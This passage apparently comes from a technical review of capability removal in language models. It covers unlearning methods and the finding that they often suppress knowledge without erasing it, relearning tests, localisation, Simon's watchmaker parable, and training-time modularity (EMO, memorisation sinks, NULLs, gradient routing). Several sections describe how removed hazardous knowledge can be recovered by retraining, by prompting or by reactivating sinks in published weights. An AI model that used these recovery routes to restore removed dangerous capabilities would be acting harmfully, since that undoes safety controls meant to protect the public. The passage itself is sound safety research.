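The methods lower accuracy on the target by similar amounts and differ mainly in how much they reduce other abilities. None lowers accuracy to 25%, the score from guessing among four options, and even LOCUS left the model with more than a third of its original advantage over guessing. The figures for other abilities are averages over five broad tests, so there could be a larger loss in a subject close to the target, such as immunology, that they don't show.

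### Low scores and missing knowledge

After unlearning or refusal training, a model can fail a test on knowledge it still has. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classifies most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression, the weakest of its three levels, where the knowledge may still be in the parameters.

A small invented model shows why training might favour suppression. It stores 100 facts, each with a strength *k*ᵢ of 1, and they all pass through one gate, *g*, which is also 1. The output for each fact is *g* × *k*ᵢ. A developer trains the outputs towards zero by minimising

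½ Σ (*g k*ᵢ)²

At the start, the gradient for the gate is 100, because every fact contributes to it, while the gradient for each fact is 1. The gate therefore closes first. If the steps are small, *g*² − Σ*k*ᵢ² stays constant, so each fact still has 99.5% of its strength when the gate reaches zero. Retraining the model on ten of the facts reopens the gate, and the other 90 return at about 96% of their original output.

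Real networks are more complicated, but the example suggests how to design a relearning test. If researchers retrain a model on the same facts they test, they can't tell whether it recovered the old knowledge or learned the facts again from the retraining. They can avoid this by retraining on some of the removed facts and testing on others that can't be inferred from the first set. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used this design in 2024 and restored most of the unlearned models' original accuracy.

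Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, ran a similar test on a model that handles images and text, after teaching it facts about invented people. They retrained each unlearned version on 10%, 20% or 30% of the people it was supposed to forget, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the rest rose by an average of 19.7 percentage points after gradient ascent, 4.7 after gradient difference, and 2.3 after their own method, which edits selected layers. Before retraining, gradient ascent had lowered accuracy to 40% and their own method to 36%, so it was almost impossible to tell from the initial scores how differently the two would hold up.

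Other recent studies also find partial recovery. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that relearning restored much of the lost performance but not all of it, and that the remaining gap was wider when more had been unlearned. Das and Roy compared several methods, each starting from about 40% accuracy on WMDP, and found that accuracy recovered with further training in every case. It recovered more slowly with LOCUS, a result they describe as "delayed rather than prevented recovery".

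*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a case in which suppressed knowledge could be recovered without retraining. After unlearning, a model rarely produced the usual sentence naming an invented author, but when the researchers supplied the sentence up to the name, the model still completed it correctly most of the time. The unlearning had mainly suppressed the wording of the answer. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, similarly concludes that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal.

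A relearning test can show that knowledge remains, but it can't prove that none does, because a longer or better-designed attempt might still succeed.

### Doubts about localisation

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) casts doubt on whether unlearning would leave less knowledge behind if it first found the right parameters to change. The researchers studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model gets the answer wrong, then restores the original activations at a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. For example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle from 0.923 to 0.001.

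They then edited the weights at different layers to make the model give a false answer. Edits did not work better in the layers that tracing had picked out. The correlation between the tracing results and editing success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

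One reason may be that the edits worked almost everywhere. Average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation between layers for tracing to explain. Another reason may be that all layers write to the same residual stream, so an edit in one can outweigh a fact stored in another without erasing it. Overwriting a fact is therefore easier than removing it and depends less on location.

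Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for unlearning in *Storage Is Not Strategy*. They taught a seven-billion-parameter model invented facts, storing each one either in the original weights or in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Their locating method identified where each fact was stored almost perfectly. But updating the adapter worked better for 35 of 36 facts, so the storage location was the better place to edit for only 17 of them. Adapters may be easier to update well, in which case the finding is more about adapters than about storage.

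A second experiment is harder to explain away. Qian and colleagues compared their method of choosing parameters with ten alternatives, including random choice. Random choice scored higher than seven of the other nine alternatives under both of the training objectives they used. The parameters their own method chose also depended on the objective, and the sets it chose for two closely related objectives shared only about a quarter of their members.

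### LACUNA: a test with a known location

Researchers can't normally check whether a method for locating a fact in a model is right, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores the fact. Comparing the method with another one shows only whether the two agree. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the location before training the model on the data.

The researchers took open models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and continued their pre-training on ordinary text mixed with the profiles of 1,200 invented people. The profiles included email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. The researchers divided the profiles into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the maskable weights, which are all the weights except the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer layers. Training on a profile could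 change only its group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change any weight.

Three groups supplied the forget set and three supplied the retain set. With 1% or 2% of the maskable weights reserved for each group, neither model memorised the profiles well enough to be useful. With 5% per group, and so 15% for the forget set, both models did, and their general abilities changed little.

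After unlearning, the researchers scored every weight based on the size and direction of its change. They defined precision as the probability that a randomly chosen forget-set weight scores higher than a randomly chosen weight outside the set. Perfect precision is 1, and chance is 0.5. They tried several scoring formulas and reported the most favourable result for each method.

They tested SimNPO and two methods that locate the weights to edit before changing them. AlphaEdit changes MLP weights in a few early and middle layers while trying to protect other facts. MemFlex uses gradients to find modules that the forget and retain data would change in different ways. For comparison, they ran gradient difference on the true forget-set weights alone and called this OracleGrad. The table gives the results for email addresses in the larger model. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

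| Method | Forget-set tokens still correct | Retain-set tokens still correct | Change in MMLU (points) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

No practical method had a precision above 0.516 for either model or any of the four kinds of personal data, while OracleGrad's was always at least 0.910. MemFlex looks as good as OracleGrad on the other measures, but it reduced the probability of the correct retained answers to almost zero, even though they still ranked first. OracleGrad kept that probability at 99.9%. SimNPO was effective at making the models forget, but it lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points.

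To test whether the unlearning lasted, the researchers trained each unlearned model on other people's data and counted how many of 100 forgotten profiles reappeared. For email addresses, a large part of the forget set reappeared after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, less after SimNPO, and least after OracleGrad. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO prevented recovery as well as OracleGrad did, although its precision was near chance. No phone numbers reappeared after MemFlex in the larger model. Precision therefore seems to help keep a capability removed, but some data stayed hidden even without it.

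The test puts methods that choose whole modules at a disadvantage. Each group's weights are scattered randomly through the network, so every module contains about the same share of them, and no choice of modules can beat chance. AlphaEdit and MemFlex could have beaten chance only by changing the right weights within the modules they chose, and Boglioni and colleagues found that neither method did. Knowledge from ordinary training may be more clustered, which would help such methods.

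OracleGrad differs from the other methods in more than its use of location. It uses a different objective from SimNPO and changes fewer weights. Boglioni and colleagues did not report results for gradient difference applied to all the weights or to a random 15% of them. Those results would have shown how much of the benefit came from knowing the location.

### Where restricting the edit has worked

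Ko and colleagues made a more direct comparison by using the same objective on different layers. They first looked for the layers that stored facts about people they had invented. To do this, they copied weights from a model that had learned the facts into one that had not. Copying only the MLP weights restored about 80% as much as copying both the MLP and attention weights. They then ranked the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by causal tracing and applied unlearning to seven of its 28 layers at a time.

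| Layers updated | Correct about forgotten people | Correct about other people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| All | 60.0% | 73.5% |
| Seven highest-ranked | 50.0% | 76.8% |
| Seven middle-ranked | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Seven lowest-ranked | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Seven at random | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Updating the seven highest-ranked layers made the model forget more and retain more than updating every layer. Updating random or lowest-ranked layers severely damaged the model, so the choice of layers mattered, although a comparison at equal levels of forgetting would have been fairer. The results come from a single run. The researchers had also added the facts by fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that facts repeated across web data may be less localised.

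Das and Roy tried to remove dangerous knowledge learned in ordinary training. Editing the modules they had located usually reduced WMDP accuracy more than editing the same number of random modules, especially when they edited only a few. Most of the effect came from a small share of the parameters in those modules. Raising the editable share from 0.1% to 1% cut accuracy from 53.7% to 41.2%. Raising it further to 5% cut accuracy only to 38.8%, and reduced retention of other abilities from 96.1% to 91.8%.

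The most precise removal so far is of memorised text. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied passages that the open Pythia language models can recite word for word. They estimated how much each parameter had contributed to memorising 64 passages, then set the most influential ones to zero. In the one-billion-parameter model, zeroing fewer than one parameter in a thousand stopped nearly all the recitation, with little effect on the loss for other text. In models up to that size, switching off a single attention head was enough.

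Yet the same analysis found that parts throughout the network contributed to memorisation. The attention head may therefore be more like the gate in the invented model than the place that stores the text. The researchers also counted one wrong token among the 32 they checked as a failure, so the model could stop reciting the text exactly and still be able to give its content. They did not test relearning.

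The distinction between storing a fact and passing it on may explain some of the disagreement about localisation. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes that edits should last better in the layers where a model looks up a fact than in the later layers that extract it. If an edit leaves the fact in the residual stream, other components might learn to extract it. On this view, a layer that causal tracing correctly identifies as one the answer depends on can still be a poor place to edit.

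### No separate location, or an unknown one?

A search for a capability's parameters can fail because the method is poor, or because the capability has no parameters of its own. A better method would solve the problem only if separate parameters exist. Otherwise, even a perfect search would find only parameters that other capabilities also depend on.

LACUNA assigns each group of profiles separate weights, so it tests only whether a method can find them. Those weights are hard to recognise. A classifier built to detect shifts caused by the masked training did only slightly better than guessing (F1 of 0.485 against 0.438). A network can therefore contain well-separated knowledge that a search for clusters in the weights would miss.

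Invented profiles are also unusually easy to separate, because one person's email address doesn't help answer questions about anyone else. Knowing where a capability is located would probably help less with one such as planning an experiment, which shares its reasoning with many harmless tasks.

Das and Roy's measurements suggest that the dangerous knowledge in WMDP is partly localized and partly separate from general abilities. The most important 20% of modules accounted for 40–49% of the measured effect within each subject. The overlap between the directions for dangerous knowledge and those for general abilities ranged from 0.19 to 0.32, where 0 means fully separate and 1 means fully shared. At an overlap of 0.25, the LOCUS projection protects other abilities by leaving a quarter of the squared length of the dangerous directions in place, and better searching would not make that quarter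 safe to remove.

The overlap also varies from model to model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared different models using the same data and the same three unlearning algorithms. Models with less entangled representations gave a better balance between forgetting and retaining under all three. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that when training involves sensitive data, developers may do better to confine its effects to chosen parameters from the start than to let them spread through the whole model.

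## Does training favour separable modules, as Simon thought evolution does?

There is little reason for ordinary training to favour separable modules, or at least Simon's reason for evolution doesn't apply. He thought that stable parts protect unfinished work from interruption, and a half-trained network doesn't need that protection. Developers can add training pressures that produce separable parts, and two methods from 2026 do this without anyone naming a capability in advance. The clearest success is with knowledge that comes from a single source, but a dangerous capability probably draws on many sources.

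### The two watchmakers

Simon's parable is about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers phone them both often. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and if he puts an unfinished one down to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the subassembly he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus eventually loses his shop.

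Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time a watchmaker adds a part. Hora has 111 assemblies to complete for each watch: 100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself. Simon estimated how many times longer Tempus takes:

(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99¹⁰ / 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 4,000

The fraction 1/111 accounts for Hora's extra assemblies. The ratio 100/5 is the number of parts each watchmaker loses per call, about 100 for Tempus and five for Hora. The powers of 0.99 are their chances of finishing an assembly without a call, about nine in ten for Hora and 44 in a million for Tempus.

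Simon told his readers not to take the figure seriously, and an exact calculation roughly halves it. If the chance of a call is *p*, the average number of parts a watchmaker must add to finish an assembly of *n* parts is

((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1) / *p*

The estimate of 4,000 is too high because it counts only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although most of them succeed and take ten. The formula also gives the result for other values of *p*.

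| Chance of a call per part | Parts Tempus adds per watch | Parts Hora adds per watch | Tempus's time / Hora's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 million | 1,174 | 1,974 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |

Without interruptions, Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora also has to join his subassemblies together. Subassemblies help only when something destroys unfinished work.

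Simon also used the parable to argue that hierarchies are common because they are the complex systems that have had time to evolve. His argument is about how a system is built, so we can infer little from it about taking one apart.

### Why gradient descent is different

A network halfway through training is a working model with a higher loss. Each step of gradient descent starts from the parameters the previous step produced, and if the power fails, the developer can resume from a saved copy. Training therefore resembles the last row of the table, where subassemblies offer no advantage.

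A second example in Simon's paper suggests another difference. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500. Gradient descent gets something like a click for every parameter, because the gradient shows which way to move each one. The comparison isn't exact, because the gradient for one parameter changes as the others move, while each dial's correct setting is fixed.

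Natural selection has no such signal. In a later paper, Simon argued that an organism receives feedback only on its overall fitness, so selection works well on a complex system only if its parts are nearly independent. The economists Marengo and Dosi rely on this argument in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*. Gradient descent can improve a network even when its parts are highly interdependent, which removes another reason for separable parts to appear.

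Modularity may also depend on whether updates add to the strengths of connections or multiply them. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) simulated evolution with two kinds of mutation, one that adds a random number to the strength of an interaction and one that multiplies the strength by a random number. In their simplest test, two numbers had to add up to 1. With additive mutations, the solutions spread out over all the possible pairs, while with multiplicative mutations they gathered near (1, 0) and (0, 1), because multiplying a number close to zero leaves it close to zero. In larger simulations, where separate groups of inputs had to control separate groups of outputs, both kinds of mutation solved the problem, but multiplicative mutations produced modular networks and additive ones generally did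 not.

Gradient descent is additive. On the same problem, with the loss ½(*x* + *y* − 1)², *x* and *y* have the same gradient, so both change by the same amount. If they start at zero, they end at 0.5 each. If they start at 0.2 and 0, they end at 0.6 and 0.4. This extends the biologists' result to a case they did not discuss, and it is only suggestive. In a network with several layers, the gradient for one weight is multiplied by other weights on the same path, so weak paths grow slowly and the updates are partly multiplicative.

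### Modules in simulated evolution

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon noted in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* that simulated evolution also typically produced highly non-modular networks. They suggested that the simulations lacked "modularly varying goals", which are goals that each combine the same subgoals in a different way. When they switched repeatedly between several such goals, modular networks evolved.

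Suppose a network has to report whether there is an object on both sides of an image, and later whether there is one on either side. A network with a separate detector for each side only has to change its last step. Kashtan and Alon suggest that many such switches guide a population towards networks that are close to good solutions for all the goals, and that these networks seem to be the modular ones. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) also offers a mathematical explanation of why evolution is faster when goals switch in this way.

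Changing goals do not always produce modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports no rise in modularity among simulated hosts and parasites with alternating goals, for any combination of settings. In Marengo and Dosi's simulations, frequent change even favoured organisations that did not divide their problem at all, although it could be divided perfectly. Each new problem had the same divisions as the old one but a new random ranking of solutions, so a solved subproblem was of no use later. Change probably favours modules only if the same subgoals keep coming back.

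Different training documents combine the same subproblems, such as grammar, arithmetic and chemistry, in different ways. But each training step usually averages over many documents, so the network has to do well on all of them together and gains little from being easy to rewire.

Another hypothesis is that modules arise because connections use resources, such as the space and energy that nerve fibres take up. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved networks to decide whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained an object. They ran 50 trials that selected only for correct answers, and 50 that also selected, less strongly, for a low total connection cost. They measured modularity with a score, *Q*, that compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network.

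| After 25,000 generations | Correct answers only | Correct answers and low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity, *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of trials | 56% of trials |
| Accuracy of the median network | 98% | 100% |

Performance alone did not favour modules, because Clune and colleagues also found non-modular networks that made no mistakes. When they changed the task from "both sides" to "either side", networks evolved with the connection cost took a median of three generations to adapt, and the others took 65. Fast adaptation is good for an organism but perhaps not for capability removal, since a network that adapts quickly might also quickly relearn what was removed.

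Connection costs also raised modularity on a task that has no natural parts, though by less. They therefore tend to produce clusters whatever the task, and the clusters match separate abilities only if the task itself divides into those abilities. This fits the experiments by Golechha and colleagues, who penalised connections between clusters and got clearly separated clusters that did not specialise.

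Clune and colleagues penalised the length or the number of connections, so removing one always reduced the penalty. Developers often penalise large weights during training, but the usual penalty, on the square of each weight, favours spreading a signal across more connections. Carrying a signal through one connection of strength 1 incurs a penalty of 1, while splitting it between two connections of strength 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

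### What a division costs

Dividing a problem speeds up the search for a solution but can rule out the best one. Marengo and Dosi illustrate this with three components that can each be 0 or 1. They rank all eight combinations, with 100 the best and 010 the second best. Three people who each control one component can get stuck at 010, because changing any single component gives 110, 000 or 011, which all rank lower. If one person controls the first two components, they can change both at once and reach 100.

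In a simulation with 12 components that all depended on one another, the fully divided search was ahead for the first 180 steps. It then stayed at a local optimum, a solution that no single change could improve, while the undivided search reached the best solution after more than 3,000 steps. Marengo and Dosi also found that even weak links usually make a perfect division impossible if they are spread over all the components.

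Gradient descent changes every parameter together, so in this respect it is closer to the undivided search. But it follows the slope instead of trying whole combinations, so it can still settle on a solution that isn't the best. A developer who forces a network into parts will probably lose some solutions that need the parts to change together. The developer also has to choose the parts, and Marengo and Dosi argue that finding the best division of a problem is harder than solving the problem. This is a good reason to let training find the division.

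### EMO: one pool of experts for each document

Wang, Bhagia and Min introduced such a method in *EMO* in May 2026. It changes how a mixture-of-experts model chooses experts during training. In a standard model, the router chooses separately for each token, so a single document may use most of the experts. EMO gives each document a pool of experts, and the router must choose from that pool for every token in the document. The only information the method needs is where each document begins and ends.

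Let *p*ₜ(*i*) be the probability that the router gives to expert *i* for token *t*. The rule has three steps:

1. Average *p*ₜ(*i*) over all the tokens in the document, and put the *d* experts with the highest averages in the pool, *D*.
2. For each token, set the probability of every expert outside *D* to zero, and divide the others by their sum so that they add up to 1.
3. Send the token to the *k* experts with the highest remaining probabilities.

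For example, suppose there are four experts and a document's average probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With *d* = 2, the pool contains experts 1 and 2. One token in the document has probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so a standard router would send it to expert 3. Under EMO, its probabilities become 1/3, 2/3, 0 and 0, and it goes to expert 2.

Experts in a pool therefore have to handle everything in the document, including punctuation and prepositions. Related documents tend to use similar pools, and the experts in those pools come to specialise in the subject. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by the experts they used, the groups in a standard model were categories such as prepositions and definite articles, while those in EMO were subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics.

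Two details made this work. Most mixture-of-experts models are trained with a penalty that spreads the work evenly over the experts. When the penalty is applied to a few documents at a time, it pushes each document to use many experts, but EMO needs each document to use few. Wang and colleagues applied it over a much larger set of documents, so the work could even out across them. They also drew the pool size *d* at random for each document, because a model trained with one pool size worked well only at that size.

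EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which each token uses 1 billion, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Each layer has 127 experts for the router to choose from and one that is always active. The researchers also trained a standard model of the same design on the same data. They then chose the most relevant experts for each subject in a test, discarded the rest and measured accuracy. With 25% of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model about 10. With 12.5% left, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. With all its experts, the standard model scored only 42.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so a loss of 15 points leaves it little better than guessing.

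The next table shows accuracy as the number of experts falls. The late EMO column shows results for a standard model that used the EMO rule only for a final 50 billion tokens of training.

| Experts kept | MMLU, EMO | MMLU, late EMO | MMLU-Pro, EMO | GSM8K, EMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% | 17.6% | 11.7% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% | 16.6% | 12.2% |
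| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% | 14.7% | 6.9% |

Late EMO is less modular than EMO used from the start of training, but it seems to keep much more of its accuracy than a standard model does. A developer may therefore be able to add some modularity near the end of training.

With all its experts, EMO was slightly worse than the standard model on four of the five sets of tests. It scored 63.1% against 63.9% on nine multiple-choice tests, 57.9% against 59.7% on five tests with written answers, 18.5% against 19.3% on MMLU-Pro, and 12.0% against 13.9% on GSM8K. On MMLU it was 0.4 points better. Wang and colleagues say that EMO matches the standard model. That is fair for most of these results, but the loss on GSM8K is about a seventh of the standard model's score. We would expect small losses like these from a restriction on how parts can combine.

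### Keeping a subject and removing it

These results show that a few experts are enough to handle a subject. To test capability removal, the developer must instead discard the experts for a subject and check that the model can no longer handle it. If two groups of experts can each handle virology, both pass the EMO test, but the model can still handle virology after the developer discards either group.

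The remaining experts may also hold knowledge of subjects other than the one they were chosen for. Wang and colleagues did not test the reduced models on other subjects, so a developer who kept only the mathematics experts could not conclude from their results that the model had lost its knowledge of biology. Every reduced model also keeps the attention layers and the expert that is always active, and either could hold some of the knowledge the developer wanted to remove.

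When the experts to keep were picked at random, accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing. So the chosen experts do something that most others can't. But removing most of a model at random also damages its general ability to read and answer questions, so this result doesn't show that only the discarded experts had the knowledge.

Wang and colleagues suggest switching off groups of experts for risky subjects, such as specialised biomedical knowledge, but only as a direction for future work. This would resemble the experiment on Command A+, where blocking a family of experts usually harmed other abilities too. Blocking experts in EMO might well harm other abilities less, because subjects share fewer experts. On a similarity scale where 1 means that two subjects use the experts in the same proportions, most pairs of subjects scored above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO. The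 difference was smaller in the early layers, where neither model separated subjects much.

### Memorisation sinks

Another line of work began with passages that a model memorises because they occur many times in its training data. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, repeated 100 short stories 128 times each in a training set with 20,000 others, then tried to delete the neurons that stored the repeated stories. This damaged the model more than deleting memorised strings of random tokens did. They also proved, for a simplified network, that gradient descent stores a natural passage by reusing the features used for general language. The proof relies on gradient descent's tendency to find solutions with small weights, which also explains the even split between *x* and *y* above.

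Their first remedy was to divide the neurons strictly, so that repeated stories updated only the memorisation neurons and all other text updated only the general ones. The resulting model was worse than an ordinary one, partly because its general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorisation neurons made it worse still. Those neurons had stayed active during training on other text, so the general neurons had learned to rely on their output, even though the two groups never shared an update.

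Memorisation sinks solve both problems by dividing the network less strictly. In the small experiments, 70% of the neurons in each MLP layer were shared and always active, and the other 30% were sinks. Each passage activated its own fixed selection of about a third of the sinks, and training updated every active neuron as usual. The shared neurons could learn from all the text, but they could not come to depend on any given sink because it was usually off.

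Nothing in this procedure tells the network to put memorised text in the sinks. It ends up there because of forgetting, which is the closest thing in training to the watchmakers' telephone:

1. When the model reads a passage, the shared neurons and the passage's sinks both learn part of it.
2. Before the passage comes round again, other text changes the shared neurons and partly erases what they learned. It changes the sinks much less, because most of it doesn't activate them.
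3. At the next reading, the sinks still hold most of their part, and both groups learn some of what is missing.
4. Once the sinks can predict the passage well, little error remains to train the shared neurons, and other text erases what they still hold.

To illustrate the speed with invented numbers, suppose a fact needs a total strength of 1 and each reading adds half of the shortfall, split equally between the shared neurons and the sinks. Between readings, the shared neurons lose 50% of their strength and the sinks lose 1%.

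| Readings | Strength in shared neurons | Strength in sinks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Eventually | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The shared neurons first learn some of the fact and then lose it. Ghosal and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a real network. The loss on memorised stories, measured with the sinks off, fell at first and rose again later in training. General knowledge stays in the shared neurons because many passages reinforce it there, while the sinks for any one passage are rarely trained on it.

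In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones, so up to half of the measured memorisation remained. The models did about as well on new stories as ordinary models trained on the same repeated data. The method still worked when up to 10% of the repetitions had wrong labels, but it worked much less well at 50%.

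### NULLs: sinks for each source

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (June 2026), Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan extended the idea from repeated passages to whole sources. A source can be a single document, everything from one publisher or a cluster of related texts. They call the resulting models NULLs and the shared neurons the backbone. A source's name determines which sinks it uses.

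They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia, treating each of about 6 million articles as a separate source. Each MLP layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks. Two articles therefore share about one sink per layer on average (100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25), although about 75,000 articles use each sink.

To make the model forget an article, they switched off its sinks and switched on those of the most similar other article. They tested it with fill-in-the-blank questions, scored by

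truth ratio = probability of the correct answer / average probability of plausible wrong answers

with an adjustment for the length of the answers. A ratio above 1 means that the model prefers the correct answer. As a standard of comparison, they also trained a model that had never seen the articles in question.

Facts found only in the deleted article mostly disappeared, as they did in the retrained model. Facts that also appeared in other articles survived in both models, as did some that appeared only in the deleted article but could be inferred from the rest of Wikipedia. Two ordinary unlearning methods reduced knowledge of similar articles about as fast as knowledge of the target article.

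In a second test, on a larger body of text, Ghosal and colleagues divided ordinary web text into 5,000 clusters by subject and added the seven Harry Potter books as one more source. With the books' sinks turned off, the model's loss on the books and its answers to questions about them matched those of a model trained without the books. Given the first words of the series, the model continued with a report about a city council. Prompts optimised to extract the text worked no better on it than on the model trained without the books.

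They also tested relearning, by training the model on some of the Harry Potter text and measuring the loss on the rest. With its sinks off, the model relearned at about the same rate as one that had never seen the books. When an ordinary unlearning method was used instead, further training reversed the removal within ten steps. NULLs averaged 56.0% on four general tests and a standard model averaged 55.5%, so the separation did not measurably reduce general performance at this size.

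For a published model, switching off sinks isn't enough. The weights are still in the file, and an attacker who knows the source's name can work out which sinks to switch on. The relearning test assumes that the attacker leaves them off. Ghosal and colleagues say a developer can permanently set the weights of a source's sinks to zero, but the results they report are for switching. Zeroing would be harmless for one article, since every other article would lose, on average, about 1 of its 100 sinks in each layer. But zeroing the sinks of 55 articles would remove about half of all the sinks, because 0.9875⁵⁵ ≈ 0.5. A developer who expects to delete many sources needs larger groups, or sinks that overlap less.

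### Which conditions the parts meet

The pressures described here lead to different kinds of separation, and the researchers tested different conditions.

| Condition | Connection costs | EMO | NULLs, facts from one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak coupling | Fewer links between modules | Yes, for experts that a subject doesn't need | Yes |
| Simple interface | Not tested | Yes, the router uses the experts that are left | Yes, another source's sinks take over |
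| Selectivity | Only if the task has separate parts | Not tested by removal | Yes |
| No copy elsewhere | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, judged against retraining |
| Persistence under further training | Not tested | Not tested | Yes for the Harry Potter books, with their sinks off |

NULLs come closest to meeting all five, but they do so for knowledge that is unusually easy to separate. The model learned about Hogwarts mainly from seven books, and the facts that vanished when a Wikipedia article was switched off were those found nowhere else. If thousands of papers and textbooks explain how viruses infect cells, and each is its own source, they all reinforce that knowledge in the backbone, and it will remain there when any one of them is switched off. Switching off one source therefore suits a publisher who wants an article withdrawn, but not someone who wants to remove a model's knowledge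 of virology.

A developer could treat all texts about virology as one source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books. Virology would have its own sinks, but the backbone would still learn much of the same material from texts on medicine and general biology. The developer would also have to decide before training which texts belong to the group, because the researchers have no method for removing a source they did not define in advance. Choosing those texts amounts to labelling the capability, so the developer might as well use the label to control where the model learns it.

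## Can a chosen capability be confined to a removable module during training?

Developers can confine much of what a model learns about a subject to a chosen module if they can label a good part of the text on that subject. Deleting the module then leaves the model with about as little knowledge of the subject as one trained without that text. Researchers have shown this in models of up to 5 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Deleting the module doesn't remove what the model learned about the subject from other text.

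### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way for developers to choose which examples change which parameters. In its simplest form, it adds one factor to the usual update:

new parameter = old parameter − step size × mask × gradient

The mask depends on both the parameter and the training text. A mask of 1 leaves the update unchanged, and a mask of 0 cancels it. For example, whenever the model trains on a virology paper, a developer could set the mask to 0 for every parameter outside a chosen module. The whole network still helps predict the next word of the paper, but the update changes only the module.

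The original version puts the masks on the error signals that travel backwards through the network. If unit *v* passes its output to several units *u*, the routed gradient at *v* is

gradient at *v* = Σᵤ α(*v*,*u*) × gradient at *u* × ∂*u*/∂*v*

With every α equal to 1, this is ordinary training. Setting an α to 0 stops the error from passing back along that connection.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and redraws it from them. They let digits 0 to 4 train only the first 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 only the other 16. A new decoder given only the second 16 could redraw 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. An ordinary network trained only on 0 to 4 did not show this separation. Its 32 numbers were also good enough for redrawing 5 to 9, presumably because the digits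 share strokes and curves.

Researchers added spare neurons to a 28-million-parameter language model and trained it on children's stories. They routed the training updates from stories that mentioned forests or trees towards the spare neurons, then deleted those neurons after training. When some of the forest stories had no label, this removed more of the model's ability on forest stories than data filtering did, and the removal held up better after retraining on 64 forest stories. With complete labels, filtering held up best against retraining. Routing also made the models worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

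In a larger test, deletion alone was again not selective. Cloud and colleagues steered 20 words, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Brief fine-tuning on web text repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on web text.

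### Reserving parameters for biology

*Selective modularity*, a research agenda on gradient routing, recommends two changes that reduce this damage. One is to mask the parameter updates but not the error signals, so that earlier layers still learn from the whole error. The other is to train the network with the module switched off some of the time. In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues made both changes in a method called selective gradient masking (SGTM), which divides the training text into three kinds.

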